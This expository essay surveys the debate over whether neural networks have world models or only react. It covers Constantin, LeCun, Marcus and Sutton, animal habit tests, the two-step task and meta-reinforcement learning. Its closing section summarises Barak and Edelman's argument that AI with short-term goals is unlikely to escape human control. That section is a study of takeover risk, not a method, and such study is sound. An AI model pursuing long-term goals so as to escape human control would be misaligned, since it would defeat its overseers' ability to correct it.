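# Do neural networks have a conceptual world model, or do they only react?

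## The claim and the argument behind it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Neural networks run today's chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs. Critics have long argued that neural networks have no concepts and no model of the world. In their view, networks learn resemblances between inputs, or statistics about which words follow which, and can therefore only respond to the current input. Such a system might make a good move or give a good answer, but never because it represents what the move or answer will lead to. Some critics conclude that these systems cannot pursue goals over time.

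Some researchers still describe language models as reactive. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that the models can represent game states, geographical coordinates and some elementary physics internally, but still calls them "often reactive rather than truly predictive". Others draw the opposite conclusion from similar findings. *Beyond World Models* (2025) sets two well-known statements side by side. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suggested that people and animals learn internal models of how the world works and that this may be what machines lack. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that language models build models of the world complex enough that he was comfortable saying they understand it to some extent. The disagreement is partly about machines, but a good deal of it is about what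 "world model" means.

### How a network learns and acts

A network consists of nodes and the connections between them. Each node takes in numbers from the nodes that feed it, multiplies each by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes on a single number, y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The strengths w are the network's *weights*. Training sets them, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. The numbers the nodes compute for a particular input are the network's *activations*, and these change with every input. When researchers say that a network "represents" something, they normally mean that a pattern in its activations corresponds to that thing. For instance, while a network processes the record of a chess game, a pattern in its activations might correspond to the position on the board.

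Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. For a text x₁, x₂, x₃, …, training maximises the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. One branch of the critics' argument starts from the fact that this formula has no terms for objects, acts or outcomes.

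In another kind of training, reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score as its reward, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. In chess the score may arrive only when the game ends, so the method has to divide the credit among the earlier moves. Developers use a version of this to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards the outputs they rated well. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it instead. Most chatbots have gone through both kinds of training, so "it only predicts the next word" describes one stage of their training.

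A system's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. A robot's policy might turn camera images into motor commands. A language model's policy turns the text so far into the next token, if we count each token as an action.

Researchers have two tools for testing what goes on inside a network. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact, such as whether a certain chess square is empty, from the network's activations. An *intervention* changes the activations to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. If researchers then alter the activations so that the square reads as empty, and the network starts to choose moves as though the square were empty, they have evidence that the network was also using the information.

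### The argument in four steps

None of the critics below states the whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it runs like this:

1. To act other than reactively, a system needs concepts of things and of outcomes. (*Reactive* means choosing an act from present input and stored associations, without using any representation of what the act will lead to.)
2. Current networks learn only percepts, meaning clusters of inputs that resemble each other by some measure, or else the statistics of words.
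3. So current networks can only react.
4. So they cannot pursue goals over time.

The first premise concerns what acting for an outcome requires, and no measurement of a network could settle it alone. The claim that networks learn only percepts or word statistics is empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it. If both hold, networks can only react. The conclusion about goals also assumes that a purely reactive system cannot pursue a goal over time, which critics tend not to state. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it keeps a room at twenty degrees for years and represents nothing about the future. Perhaps it is not really pursuing a goal, or perhaps harder goals are different in kind, but either reply needs an argument.

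### Percepts and concepts

The writer Sarah Constantin drew the distinction between percepts and concepts in a 2017 essay, *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*. She starts from logic. People can use statements such as "all men are mortal", which cover every member of a kind, and to assign a probability to such a statement, one must first say what it covers. If the data are images of 64×64 pixels, that means saying which images are men. With one brightness value per pixel, "men" is a region in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the camera later switches to 128×128 pixels, "men" has to be a region in a space with 16,384 dimensions. Something must ensure that both regions represent the same kind of thing, and that whatever was true of "all men" before the change is still true after it.

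She calls a type of object a concept if it behaves properly under such changes. Images that are close to a stick figure pixel by pixel form only a percept. She did not think anybody, including herself, knew how to implement concepts in machine learning, and said, "I really don't know what concepts are."

Her doubt about networks rests on two arguments. The first, a mathematical one, is that a neural network is a simplified probabilistic model, so if nobody can solve a problem with the general kind of model, nobody can solve it with a network either. But she notes that a restricted model is sometimes easier to work with, because certain algorithms that can fail on probabilistic models with cycles do work on networks without cycles. The second, about how discoveries happen, is that anyone who expects general intelligence from existing methods has to believe that networks will discover how to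 represent objects without any person understanding how. A robot that learns to cross a room might come to represent chairs and tables, and even the general fact that dropped objects fall, but she was sceptical. She thought image recognition worked because researchers already understood something about vision. Natural images are mostly smooth, and the standard design for image networks exploits this. In biology, by contrast, larger drug-screening programmes had not reliably led to more successful drugs.

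The argument that networks will not learn concepts because we do not understand them assumes that training finds only what people could have specified themselves. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. Training requires a score that a computer can calculate and a network flexible enough to contain a good solution, but nobody has to be able to describe that solution. The example of vision supports the assumption less than it seems to. Researchers built what they knew about smoothness into the wiring of image networks, but no one wrote down what a dog looks like.

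A reader who replied on a discussion forum in 2017 asked which results would surprise somebody who held Constantin's view, and offered three. In DCGAN, an image generator, researchers averaged the internal codes of pictures that shared an attribute, such as glasses. By adding and subtracting these averages, they could put glasses on a face without changing the rest of it. InfoGAN, another image generator, learned a variable for the rotation of a face, although it saw only flat pictures and nobody had built in a notion of three dimensions. A network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews contained a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. The reader also wanted both sides to agree on test problems in advance, so that critics couldn't decide, each time a network solved one, that the problem had never required concepts.

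These results count heavily against the bridging premise, which was one of the main reasons for believing that networks learn only percepts. Training produced variables for glasses, rotation and sentiment, though nobody had specified them. The results are much weaker evidence that networks learn concepts in the 2017 essay's sense, because none of the experiments tested whether a variable still picks out the same thing when the form of the input changes. A direction for glasses inside one image generator could be a high-level percept in the essay's terms. Another participant in the exchange argued similarly that it is not very surprising for the review network to track sentiment, since sentiment is a good predictor of what a review will say next, and that whether the variable is useful for a different task is a matter of luck.

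In April 2023 Constantin added two requirements in *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*. To think "I need to do this to get to my goal", a system must reason about causes, which means working out what would happen if it took actions it has not taken. Knowing which things usually occur together is not enough. The system must also keep its goal when its concepts change. A chess engine trained on one encoding of the board generally can't transfer its skill to another, and a goal that depends on one set of concepts may likewise get lost when the system adopts a better set. Some readers objected that engineers can easily attach a vision network to a chess network so that it plays from pictures of the board. Others answered that the engineers have done the translating in that case. Another objection, about causes, seems stronger. A system that plays video games acts and sees what follows, so data for learning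 about consequences are easy to get.

In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin writes that she no longer stands by the 2023 essay as written and expects the industry to build full minds sooner or later. Her stated reasons are mostly about people and money: investors did fund AI-trained robots, and ambitious researchers did find backing. They are not findings about the inside of networks. She still doubts that the models of the time had "agency" or "goal-seeking", which she says she does not fully understand, but she has mostly dropped the general scepticism that once supported this conclusion.

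### Reacting and planning

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, locates the defect elsewhere. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a design with two modes of acting. In Mode-1, a perception module estimates the state of the world from the observation x, s = Enc(x), and a policy module uses that estimate to choose an act, a = A(s). He calls this a purely reactive policy, though he allows that it can be quite sophisticated and can draw on memory.

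In Mode-2, which takes longer, an actor module proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states step by step, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). A cost module scores how undesirable each predicted state is and adds up the scores, F = Σ C(s[t]). The actor then revises the sequence to lower F, several times if necessary, carries out the first action or the first few, and starts the loop again from a new observation. Control engineers have long used this procedure, called model-predictive control. In the new proposal, the system learns the world model and part of the cost, both of which engineers would traditionally supply.

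Mode-1 already includes an estimate of the state of the world, so a system that is reactive in this sense can have a detailed representation of its surroundings, and perhaps even concepts that would satisfy Constantin. It does not use Pred. A probe that reads a chess position out of a network's activations therefore does not refute LeCun, who could accept the result and say that the network has a good perception module.

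The same paper describes how to turn planning into reaction. The system runs in Mode-2 and records the actions it chooses. Training then adjusts the policy A to produce those actions directly, by minimising the difference between them and its own output. LeCun describes the skills as "compiled" into a reactive policy. The compiled policy acts without predicting anything, but its actions serve distant goals about as well as the plans it learned from, at least in situations like those it trained on. This is a problem for the last step of the four-step argument, because "reactive" describes only how a system chooses an action in the moment, and the benefits of that action may still lie far ahead.

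LeCun's more recent statements make the same core argument. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, distinguishes two kinds of world model. An unconditional model predicts how the world will develop by itself, as astronomers predict the paths of planets. A conditional or causal model predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. Planning requires a causal model and a search through possible actions, and LeCun says there is "no search in a pure LLM". He allows that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a separate network to pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive form of search and no longer counts such systems as pure language models.

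He also thinks the search should be over abstract representations rather than words. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road. This difficulty is less apparent with text, because the vocabulary is finite and a network can assign a probability to each possible next word. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

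LeCun's examples of what language models do badly have changed more than his explanation of why. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things that language models are not good at. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that next-word prediction excels at coding and mathematics, which consist of predictable sequences, while most of the real world is far less predictable. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes his requirement that any system acting "in the real world or the digital world" be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. This requirement is in tension with his concession about coding. A program that edits code, runs it and repairs what fails is acting in the digital world. If it does so well, either it predicts consequences to some degree or good action needs less prediction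 than he supposes. His other evidence, that no robot matches a ten-year-old and no car drives itself everywhere, concerns only the physical world. LeCun also has a stake in the answer. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models and raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, turn a similar view into an argument about training objectives. A language model learns to predict tokens from earlier tokens, whereas a world model learns the function s[t+1] = f(s[t], a[t]), which predicts the next state from the current state and takes the action as an explicit input. They concede that probes have found the states of entities, spatial relations and simple physical regularities in language models. They claim only that nothing in next-token training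 *forces* those representations to be causally consistent or to update correctly when something changes. They add that one text can describe many different states, so text alone, in any amount, may not determine which state it describes.

Part of their case is a calculation about long tasks. If each token has probability p of keeping the reasoning on a valid path, the chance that it is still valid after n tokens is pⁿ. For n = 1,000, that is about 37% when p = 0.999 and less than one in 20,000 when p = 0.99. The arithmetic is right, but it treats errors as independent and permanent, so it does not apply to a model that rereads and corrects its work.

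They also ran an experiment with a game called FLUX, whose rules they wrote entirely in ordinary language. They converted the rules into an explicit simulator and trained reinforcement-learning agents on its internal state, while language models played from text. The trained agents won about 79% of the time and the language models about 11%. But the agents had both received the exact state of the game and practised it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The result is equally consistent with a language model that has no world model of FLUX and one that formed such a model from the rules but used it badly.

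### Errors, goals and surprise

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and for years one of the best-known critics of deep learning, argues mainly from the mistakes models make. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he points to models that fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from peg to peg, once the stack has eight discs. He also cites illegal moves in chess. In 2025 he called for systems that keep a persistent record of the entities in some part of the world and update it as things change. He hopes for AI that combines the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the speed of computers.

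*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reconstructs the reasoning behind such examples. The argument is that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, makes mistakes that no human would make and that a system able to model the world would avoid. GPT must therefore lack a particular skill, "world-modeling", and feeding it more data would only produce something like a giant lookup table. The essay replies that people do not have a clean world model either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when all goes well.

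That reply lowers the standard, perhaps to the right level, but it does not refute Marcus. He asks for a persistent record, and researchers can test for one. If a network's record of the board drifts from the real position after thirty moves, the network lacks what he asks for, whatever is true of people. His inference from errors is weaker than his definition, because the same illegal move could come from a network with no record of the board, one whose record is partly wrong, or one whose record is right but has too little influence on the output. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases with probes and interventions, but not from behavioural failures alone. Examples of failure also become outdated quickly, because each comes from a particular model in a particular year.

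Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argues that language models have no world model. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, he says an agent has four parts: a policy, a value function that gives a number for how well things are going, a perception component that works out where the agent is, and a transition model, which is the agent's belief about what will follow from its actions. He uses the term "model of the world" only for the transition model. He says language models can predict what people will say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

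Patel objected that a network could hardly imitate trillions of words of text without modelling what the text is about. Sutton answered that imitating people who have a model of the world is not the same as having one. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because text is full of reports of what happened, and predicting the next line of a laboratory notebook means predicting the result of an experiment through someone's report of it. Sutton is more convincing when he says that the network, while learning from text, never acts and then compares the outcome with what it expected.

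Patel next objected that you can ask a model what the user is likely to say next, and it will make a prediction. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but denied that this was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model would not be surprised if things turned out otherwise. By surprise he means learning, where an unexpected event changes the system. A network whose weights stay fixed after training fails this test, however accurate its predictions are and whatever a probe finds inside it. Patel pointed out that a model working on a math problem can abandon an approach that fails and try another. This changes the model's activations but not its weights. Whether that is enough depends on how long the change must last, and Sutton requires it to persist.

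Sutton conceded more about goals. He said that next-token prediction is not a goal because predicting the tokens does not influence them. Patel said that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is closer to standard planning, and that a system there can have the goal of finding a proof. He therefore accepts that a language model can have a goal in at least one domain. His remaining objection concerns the empirical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions by acting.

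Sutton's views also count partly against Constantin's bridging premise and partly for it. He reads the history of AI as a victory for general methods, search and learning, over methods that build in human knowledge. His favourite example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess without human games and will sacrifice pieces for a long-term advantage in position. Its designers supplied the rules and a search procedure but did not have to explain when such a sacrifice is sound. However, he denies that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, makes a network generalise well from one situation to another. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers tried one representation after another until they found one that worked, which is close to Constantin's original worry.

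### One phrase, several claims

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition of "world model". Some researchers use the term for a learned transition model that an agent uses for planning. Others use it for video generators that ignore actions, or for whatever language models encode internally. The survey proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states given an action, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic images or sounds and need not allow any control.

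Most of the dispute involves two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a network has a world model if researchers can read the state of the world from its activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) defends a definition close to this one as a minimum. The definition relies on probes, so researchers can test by experiment whether a network meets it. The paper leaves a joint model of states, actions and their results for later work. In the strong sense, a world model is a coherent representation of states and of how actions change them, which the network uses and which holds up in unfamiliar cases. Ng based his remark on Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and whose activations encode the position on the board. LeCun means the strong sense or something close to it, so he and Ng could agree on every fact about Othello-GPT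 and still disagree about whether networks have world models.

The critics differ among themselves as well, and each would have to give way to different evidence.

| Critic | What networks lack | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin (in 2017) | Concepts that survive a change in the form of the input | One internal variable that picks out the same thing across formats |
| LeCun | Prediction of the next state from an imagined act, and search that uses it | A network that computes the outcomes of possible acts and chooses by them |
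| Marcus | A persistent, updatable record of entities | A record that stays accurate through a long series of changes |
| Sutton | A transition model that experience keeps correcting, and goals in the world | Lasting changes in expectation after events contradict a prediction |
| Alaswad and colleagues | Training pressure towards consistent transitions | Consistent, updatable states that arise without such pressure |

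If a single experiment shows that a probe can read a board position from a network's activations, and that intervening on that position changes the next move as predicted, it is strong evidence against the claim that the network has only word statistics. If the probe stays accurate through long games, the experiment also begins to answer Marcus, for that game. It leaves open whether the network meets LeCun's requirement, because a network can use the present position without predicting the next one, and it does not address Sutton's requirement.

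There is also a version of the claim that no such experiment can test. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the significance of any world model depends entirely on the people who interpret it, and that enriching the model brings it no closer to meaning: "A world model is a representation without a practice". The paper applies this argument to LeCun's programme as much as to language models. The argument is about meaning, so someone could accept it and still want to know whether a given network chooses its actions based on their predicted results.

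These differences matter because the key words in the four-step argument can change meaning between steps. If "concept" has Constantin's sense in the premise that acting other than reactively requires concepts, then evidence that networks lack concepts has to concern changes in the form of the input. A failed puzzle or an illegal chess move is not obviously evidence of that kind. The premise is also open to doubt. A system could in principle predict the next camera image for each possible act, pixel by pixel, and choose by the result, without any variable for "chair" or "man". LeCun objects to predicting pixels on the engineering ground that it works badly. And since his reactive mode may include a rich estimate of the state of the world, a network could have many concepts and still only react.

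## What counts as reactive behaviour

A knee jerk is reactive because it involves no representation of what it will lead to. By the same standard, much skilled behaviour is reactive too. There are at least four ways of arriving at an act, and people who argue about whether networks "only react" often have different ones in mind.

A *reflex* is a fixed link from an input to an act. Evolution or an engineer put it there, and the results of the act never change it. A *habit* is a link that past reward has strengthened. For example, a rat that got food by pressing a lever may now press it in response to the lever alone. A *compiled policy* also links input directly to act, but planning shaped it beforehand, as when the planning mode in LeCun's architecture trains the reactive mode to copy its choices. In *choice by prediction*, a system predicts the results of possible acts and chooses among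 them based on those results.

Behaviour is reactive unless the system chooses it by predicting outcomes. Reflexes, habits and compiled policies are therefore reactive, but they can still serve a purpose. A habit serves its purpose to the extent that the future resembles the past that formed it. A compiled policy can do better, because the planner that produced it may have evaluated outcomes that never occurred.

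### Hard cases

A thermostat works by reflex. It measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. The engineer knew that heating warms a room, but the device contains no such knowledge. If it is wired to an air conditioner instead, it will go on cooling a cold room indefinitely. A slightly better device might learn how long the room takes to warm up, and start the heating at five so that the room is comfortable at seven. It would then be choosing by prediction, even though its world model is a single number.

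*Intelligence without Representation* (1991), by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, described robots built from layers of simple behaviours, with no central map or plan. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places that its sensors picked out. Brooks argued that a robot can use the world as its own model by sensing it again whenever it needs information. His robots got around ordinary offices and laboratories by reacting to what they sensed, and an observer could easily have thought they were following a plan. Behaviour that looks purposeful is therefore weak evidence of prediction. But the method works only when the robot can sense whatever matters to its next act, so a robot in a dry hallway would have no cue to take an umbrella.

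A chess master can glance at a position and play a good move at once. The move could come from a compiled policy, in which years of calculation have turned into recognition, or from a very short prediction ("this wins the queen"), and its speed doesn't show which. A better test is to change what the move leads to. Suppose the master learns, just before the game, that whoever loses their queen first wins. If the instant moves came from recognition, many of them will now be bad, and the master will have to slow down and calculate. A network that contained only the compiled policy would keep playing the old moves, because it would have no other way to choose a move.

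### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation, the standard test for habits in animals, works in the same way. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used it with rats in the early 1980s. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers, each delivering pellets of a different flavour. Once the rat has learned to press both, the experimenter puts it off one flavour by pairing that flavour with illness, away from the levers. Then the rat can press the levers again, but neither delivers anything.

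If the rat presses because it expects a particular pellet, it should avoid the lever that used to deliver the spoiled flavour. If it presses out of habit, it should press both levers equally, since they were equally rewarding during training. The experimenter withholds pellets during the test because even a rat acting purely out of habit would learn to press less if it tasted the spoiled ones again. With a second lever, the experimenter can tell whether the rat has simply lost its appetite.

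At first, animals usually pass this test, but after extensive training, under the right conditions, they keep working for the spoiled reward. The same movement can therefore be goal-directed one week and habitual some weeks later, and an observer could not tell which by watching it. Latent learning is another sign that animals use more than habit. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that an animal can benefit from having explored a place before it ever found a reward there.

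Habits have proved harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes five attempts by one group to create them in healthy volunteers by overtraining, all of which failed. It also describes an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy participants did. But the patients also knew less about which outcome each response earned. Failing the test can therefore result from a strong habit or from poor knowledge of what each response earns, and either could explain why a network failed it.

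Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation experiment for language-model agents but have not run it. Researchers would use rewards to train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one for a long time. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero unannounced in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and observe what each copy does without feedback. However, a language model is trained on many descriptions of human behaviour, including habits, and may simply reproduce the pattern they describe. Researchers would therefore also switch off the pathway that links the cue to the response, leave the input unchanged, and check whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again. This works only if they can distinguish that pathway from whatever predicts outcomes.

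The concern about reading matters more for the two researchers' question, whether the agent shares a process with people, than for whether the agent only reacts. An agent that drops exactly the response whose outcome has lost its value must have some record of which response produced which outcome, even if it got its general idea of sensible behaviour from reading.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment normally changes an outcome's value only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a game that allows a similar test on every round (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). The player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* 30% of the time. For option B, these probabilities are reversed. In each state the player makes a second choice, which may or may not pay out money. The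 chances of a payout drift slowly, so the player always has something to learn.

A *model-free* learner, the formal counterpart of habit, keeps a value for each option and moves it towards whatever reward followed:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α(r − Q(A))

Here r is the reward and α sets the speed of learning. A *model-based* learner keeps a value for each state instead (the value of the better choice available there) and works out the options from those values whenever it has to choose:

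Q(A) = 0.7 V(*a*) + 0.3 V(*b*)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(*a*) + 0.7 V(*b*)

Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and α is 0.2. The player chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition, and wins (r = 1). The model-free learner raises Q(A) to 0.6, leaves Q(B) at 0.5, and tends to choose A again. The model-based learner raises V(*b*) to 0.6, which gives A a value of 0.53 and B a value of 0.57. It tends to switch to B because B leads to *b* more often than A does.

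| What happened after the player chose A | Model-free learner now prefers | Model-based learner now prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | A | A |
| Rare transition, reward | A | B |
| Common transition, no reward | B | B |
| Rare transition, no reward | B | A |

Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a reward, as habit predicts, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which habit alone can't explain. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, and the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Researchers had previously linked activity in the ventral striatum to model-free learning, but brain scans showed that it reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched the choices. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal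 activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a later study of people with alcohol use disorder, also found a mixture. If people both plan and react even in a simple game, a network may do both too.

### Habits that imitate planning

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a version of this task to a recurrent neural network, which carries activations forward from one step to the next. They trained it by a model-free method over many episodes. In their version, one second-stage state paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, with the better state chosen at random at the start of each episode. The transition probabilities stayed fixed at 75% and 25%. After training, the network's choices showed the model-based pattern perfectly. When the researchers withheld reward information from its input, it performed at chance.

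Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) developed the idea into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. Their central observation is that such a network can keep learning after its weights stop changing. They trained a network on a long series of two-armed bandits (choices between two slot machines with unknown odds), froze its weights and gave it new bandits. It tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. This learning took place in the network's activations. In a related experiment, learning in the activations was orders of magnitude faster than the learning that had set the weights.

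A model-free training method can therefore produce a system that doesn't behave like a model-free learner. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) makes a similar argument about systems that reason before they answer. In its formal model, a system can change its internal state through "thought actions" before it acts on the world. The paper shows that such thinking can amount to choosing among sub-policies the system already contains, and gives conditions under which model-free training will favour it.

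None of this establishes that Wang's network planned. Akam and colleagues had already described habits that would produce the same pattern, and the DeepMind researchers acknowledged the problem. The simplest of these habits is *reward-as-cue*, which treats the end of one round as a signal for what to do in the next. A system with this habit chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B after a reward in *b* or no reward in *a*. A model-free learner can pick up these rules by trial and error, and they match the model-based column in every row of the table even though a system following them never considers where A or B leads.

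The more sophisticated *latent-state* strategy estimates which of the two states is currently the good one, revises the estimate after each outcome, and applies a fixed rule to it, such as "if *a* is good, choose A". In a simplified version of the task, with clearer differences between good and bad states, this strategy earned about as much as real planning and produced very similar choices. Telling the two strategies apart required detailed statistical models of the choices.

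Even the plain model-free learner can look like a planner in the simplified version. When it has a firm preference, it usually chooses the better option, which makes a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one more likely. It then repeats the choice because of that preference, but a naive analysis attributes the repetition to the transition. An extra term in the analysis can correct this.

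Wang's version of the task suited all of these strategies well because one state was clearly better and the transitions never changed. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on a two-stage task and compared their choices with several strategies. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model's predictions were consistent with the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. More training also brought the networks' activity closer to the latent-state account.

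These networks are reactive in the sense defined earlier. They estimate a hidden fact about the world and revise that estimate as they get evidence, which many critics would deny. But they get from the estimate to the act through a stored association, and their knowledge that A usually leads to *a* exists only as part of that association.

Experimenters can make such habits fail. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task in which the transition probabilities sometimes reverse, so that A starts to lead mostly to *b*. The rule "if the reward is in *b*, choose B" is then wrong, and a planner that has noticed the reversal chooses A. This should reveal whether an animal is following fixed rules, but perhaps not whether a network trained on thousands of reversals is doing so. The network could learn a separate rule for each of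 the four combinations of rewarded state and transition pattern. A harder test would use a combination of rewards and transitions that never occurred in training, so that no stored rule covered it.

### Language models on the same tests

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), GPT-3 played 200 simulated games of the two-step task, presented as a written story. It became less likely to repeat its first choice after finding treasure by a rare route. The paper concludes that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach. An overlearned habit is a less likely explanation here than it was for Wang's network, because nobody had trained GPT-3 on thousands of rounds of the game. But the pattern alone can't rule out a shortcut.

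*CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments for language models, turned the task into a score for "model-basedness". It treats choices as a sign of model-based decision-making if they depend on the state the model reached in the previous round and the reward it got there. Reward-as-cue depends on the same two facts, so a model with that habit could score highly.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies the task to Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that any agent that can perform the task must learn gradually from feedback, evaluate its first choice through the transition structure, and remember that choice until the outcome arrives. This may describe how people do the task, but not all of it is necessary for success, since the latent-state strategy does as well as planning even though it doesn't evaluate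 the first choice through the transition structure.

Winnings are even less informative than patterns of choice. When Akam and colleagues simulated the original task, the model-free and model-based players each won about 56% of rounds, against 50% for random play. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found by simulation that planning brings no advantage in that task. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested small models that return a decision in a single call, along with some general models. Their average rewards on the two-step task lay between 0.49 and 0.55, where random choice earns 0.50. These scores are weak evidence of a failure to plan, because with the original odds even an excellent planner would hardly have scored higher.

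Other tests try to measure goal-directedness more broadly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers counting how many measurements a model takes before settling on a height estimate, because psychologists sometimes treat persistence as a sign of motivation. But the paper notes that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, so the count does not separate habit from deliberation, and in a devaluation experiment persistence would even be evidence of habit.

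*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent performs as well when its grid world is rearranged in ways that preserve the difficulty. It also uses probes to look for goal-relevant information in the activations before and after the agent reasons. Using both methods is sensible because an agent that fails the behavioural test may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

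### Planning horizon and training horizon

A system's *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead it considers consequences when it acts. Its *training horizon* is the length of the stretches of behaviour that training scores as one unit. A short horizon of either kind does not mean that a system only reacts.

A chess program that searches four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, is short-sighted but not reactive, because it picks its move for what follows. It generates its own legal moves, the replies to each, its answers to those and the replies to the answers. With about 30 legal moves in each position, that comes to about 810,000 final positions. The program scores these, perhaps by counting pieces, and picks the move that guarantees the best score. Its search doesn't reach a checkmate that its opponent could deliver on the sixth move, so it may play a move that allows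 one. If somebody changes the scoring so that knights are worth nothing, its next move may change without any retraining, just as a goal-directed rat stops pressing a lever when the food goes bad.

The piece count also matters, because it replaces a search of the rest of the game. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* mentions a similar idea about people, called "plan-until-habit", which proposes that we simulate a few steps and rely on stored values for later ones. A short search can therefore serve a distant goal if the stored values are good.

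A system's training horizon and planning horizon can differ widely. AlphaZero had a long training horizon because its training scored whole games. Without its search procedure, the network chooses moves directly and does no explicit planning, although researchers have found some look-ahead inside networks that choose moves this way. The four-move program needs no training. An agent that considers only the next step has the shortest possible planning horizon, and a theorem about which agents must have world models does not apply to it.

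### Barak and Edelman on short-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the distinction between short-term and long-term goals to argue that AI is unlikely to escape human control. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as "short-term" goals, because people can evaluate each product on its own merits. Making a company as valuable as possible over ten years is a long-term goal. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than people do, but they expect most of its power to come from systems with short-term goals. They think people equipped with such systems could compete with an AI that plans for years.

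One of their reasons is that the distant future is harder to predict. Beyond some point, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule, as with the weather. Another is that delayed rewards are harder to train on. If a reward arrives only after H steps, and each step has a chance ε of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is (1 − ε)ᴴ, which falls exponentially as H grows. They therefore expected developers to keep training powerful systems on short-term objectives, and argued that a long-term goal would not reliably emerge from such training unless it was correlated with the objective.

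They illustrate this with a language model that writes "blah" over and over. After about ten repetitions, the next "blah" is almost certain. A model that maximised its total score over a long output might accept a few bad scores at the start and then repeat the word forever. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored individual predictions of text that people had written and never rewarded it for making its own later text easy to predict.

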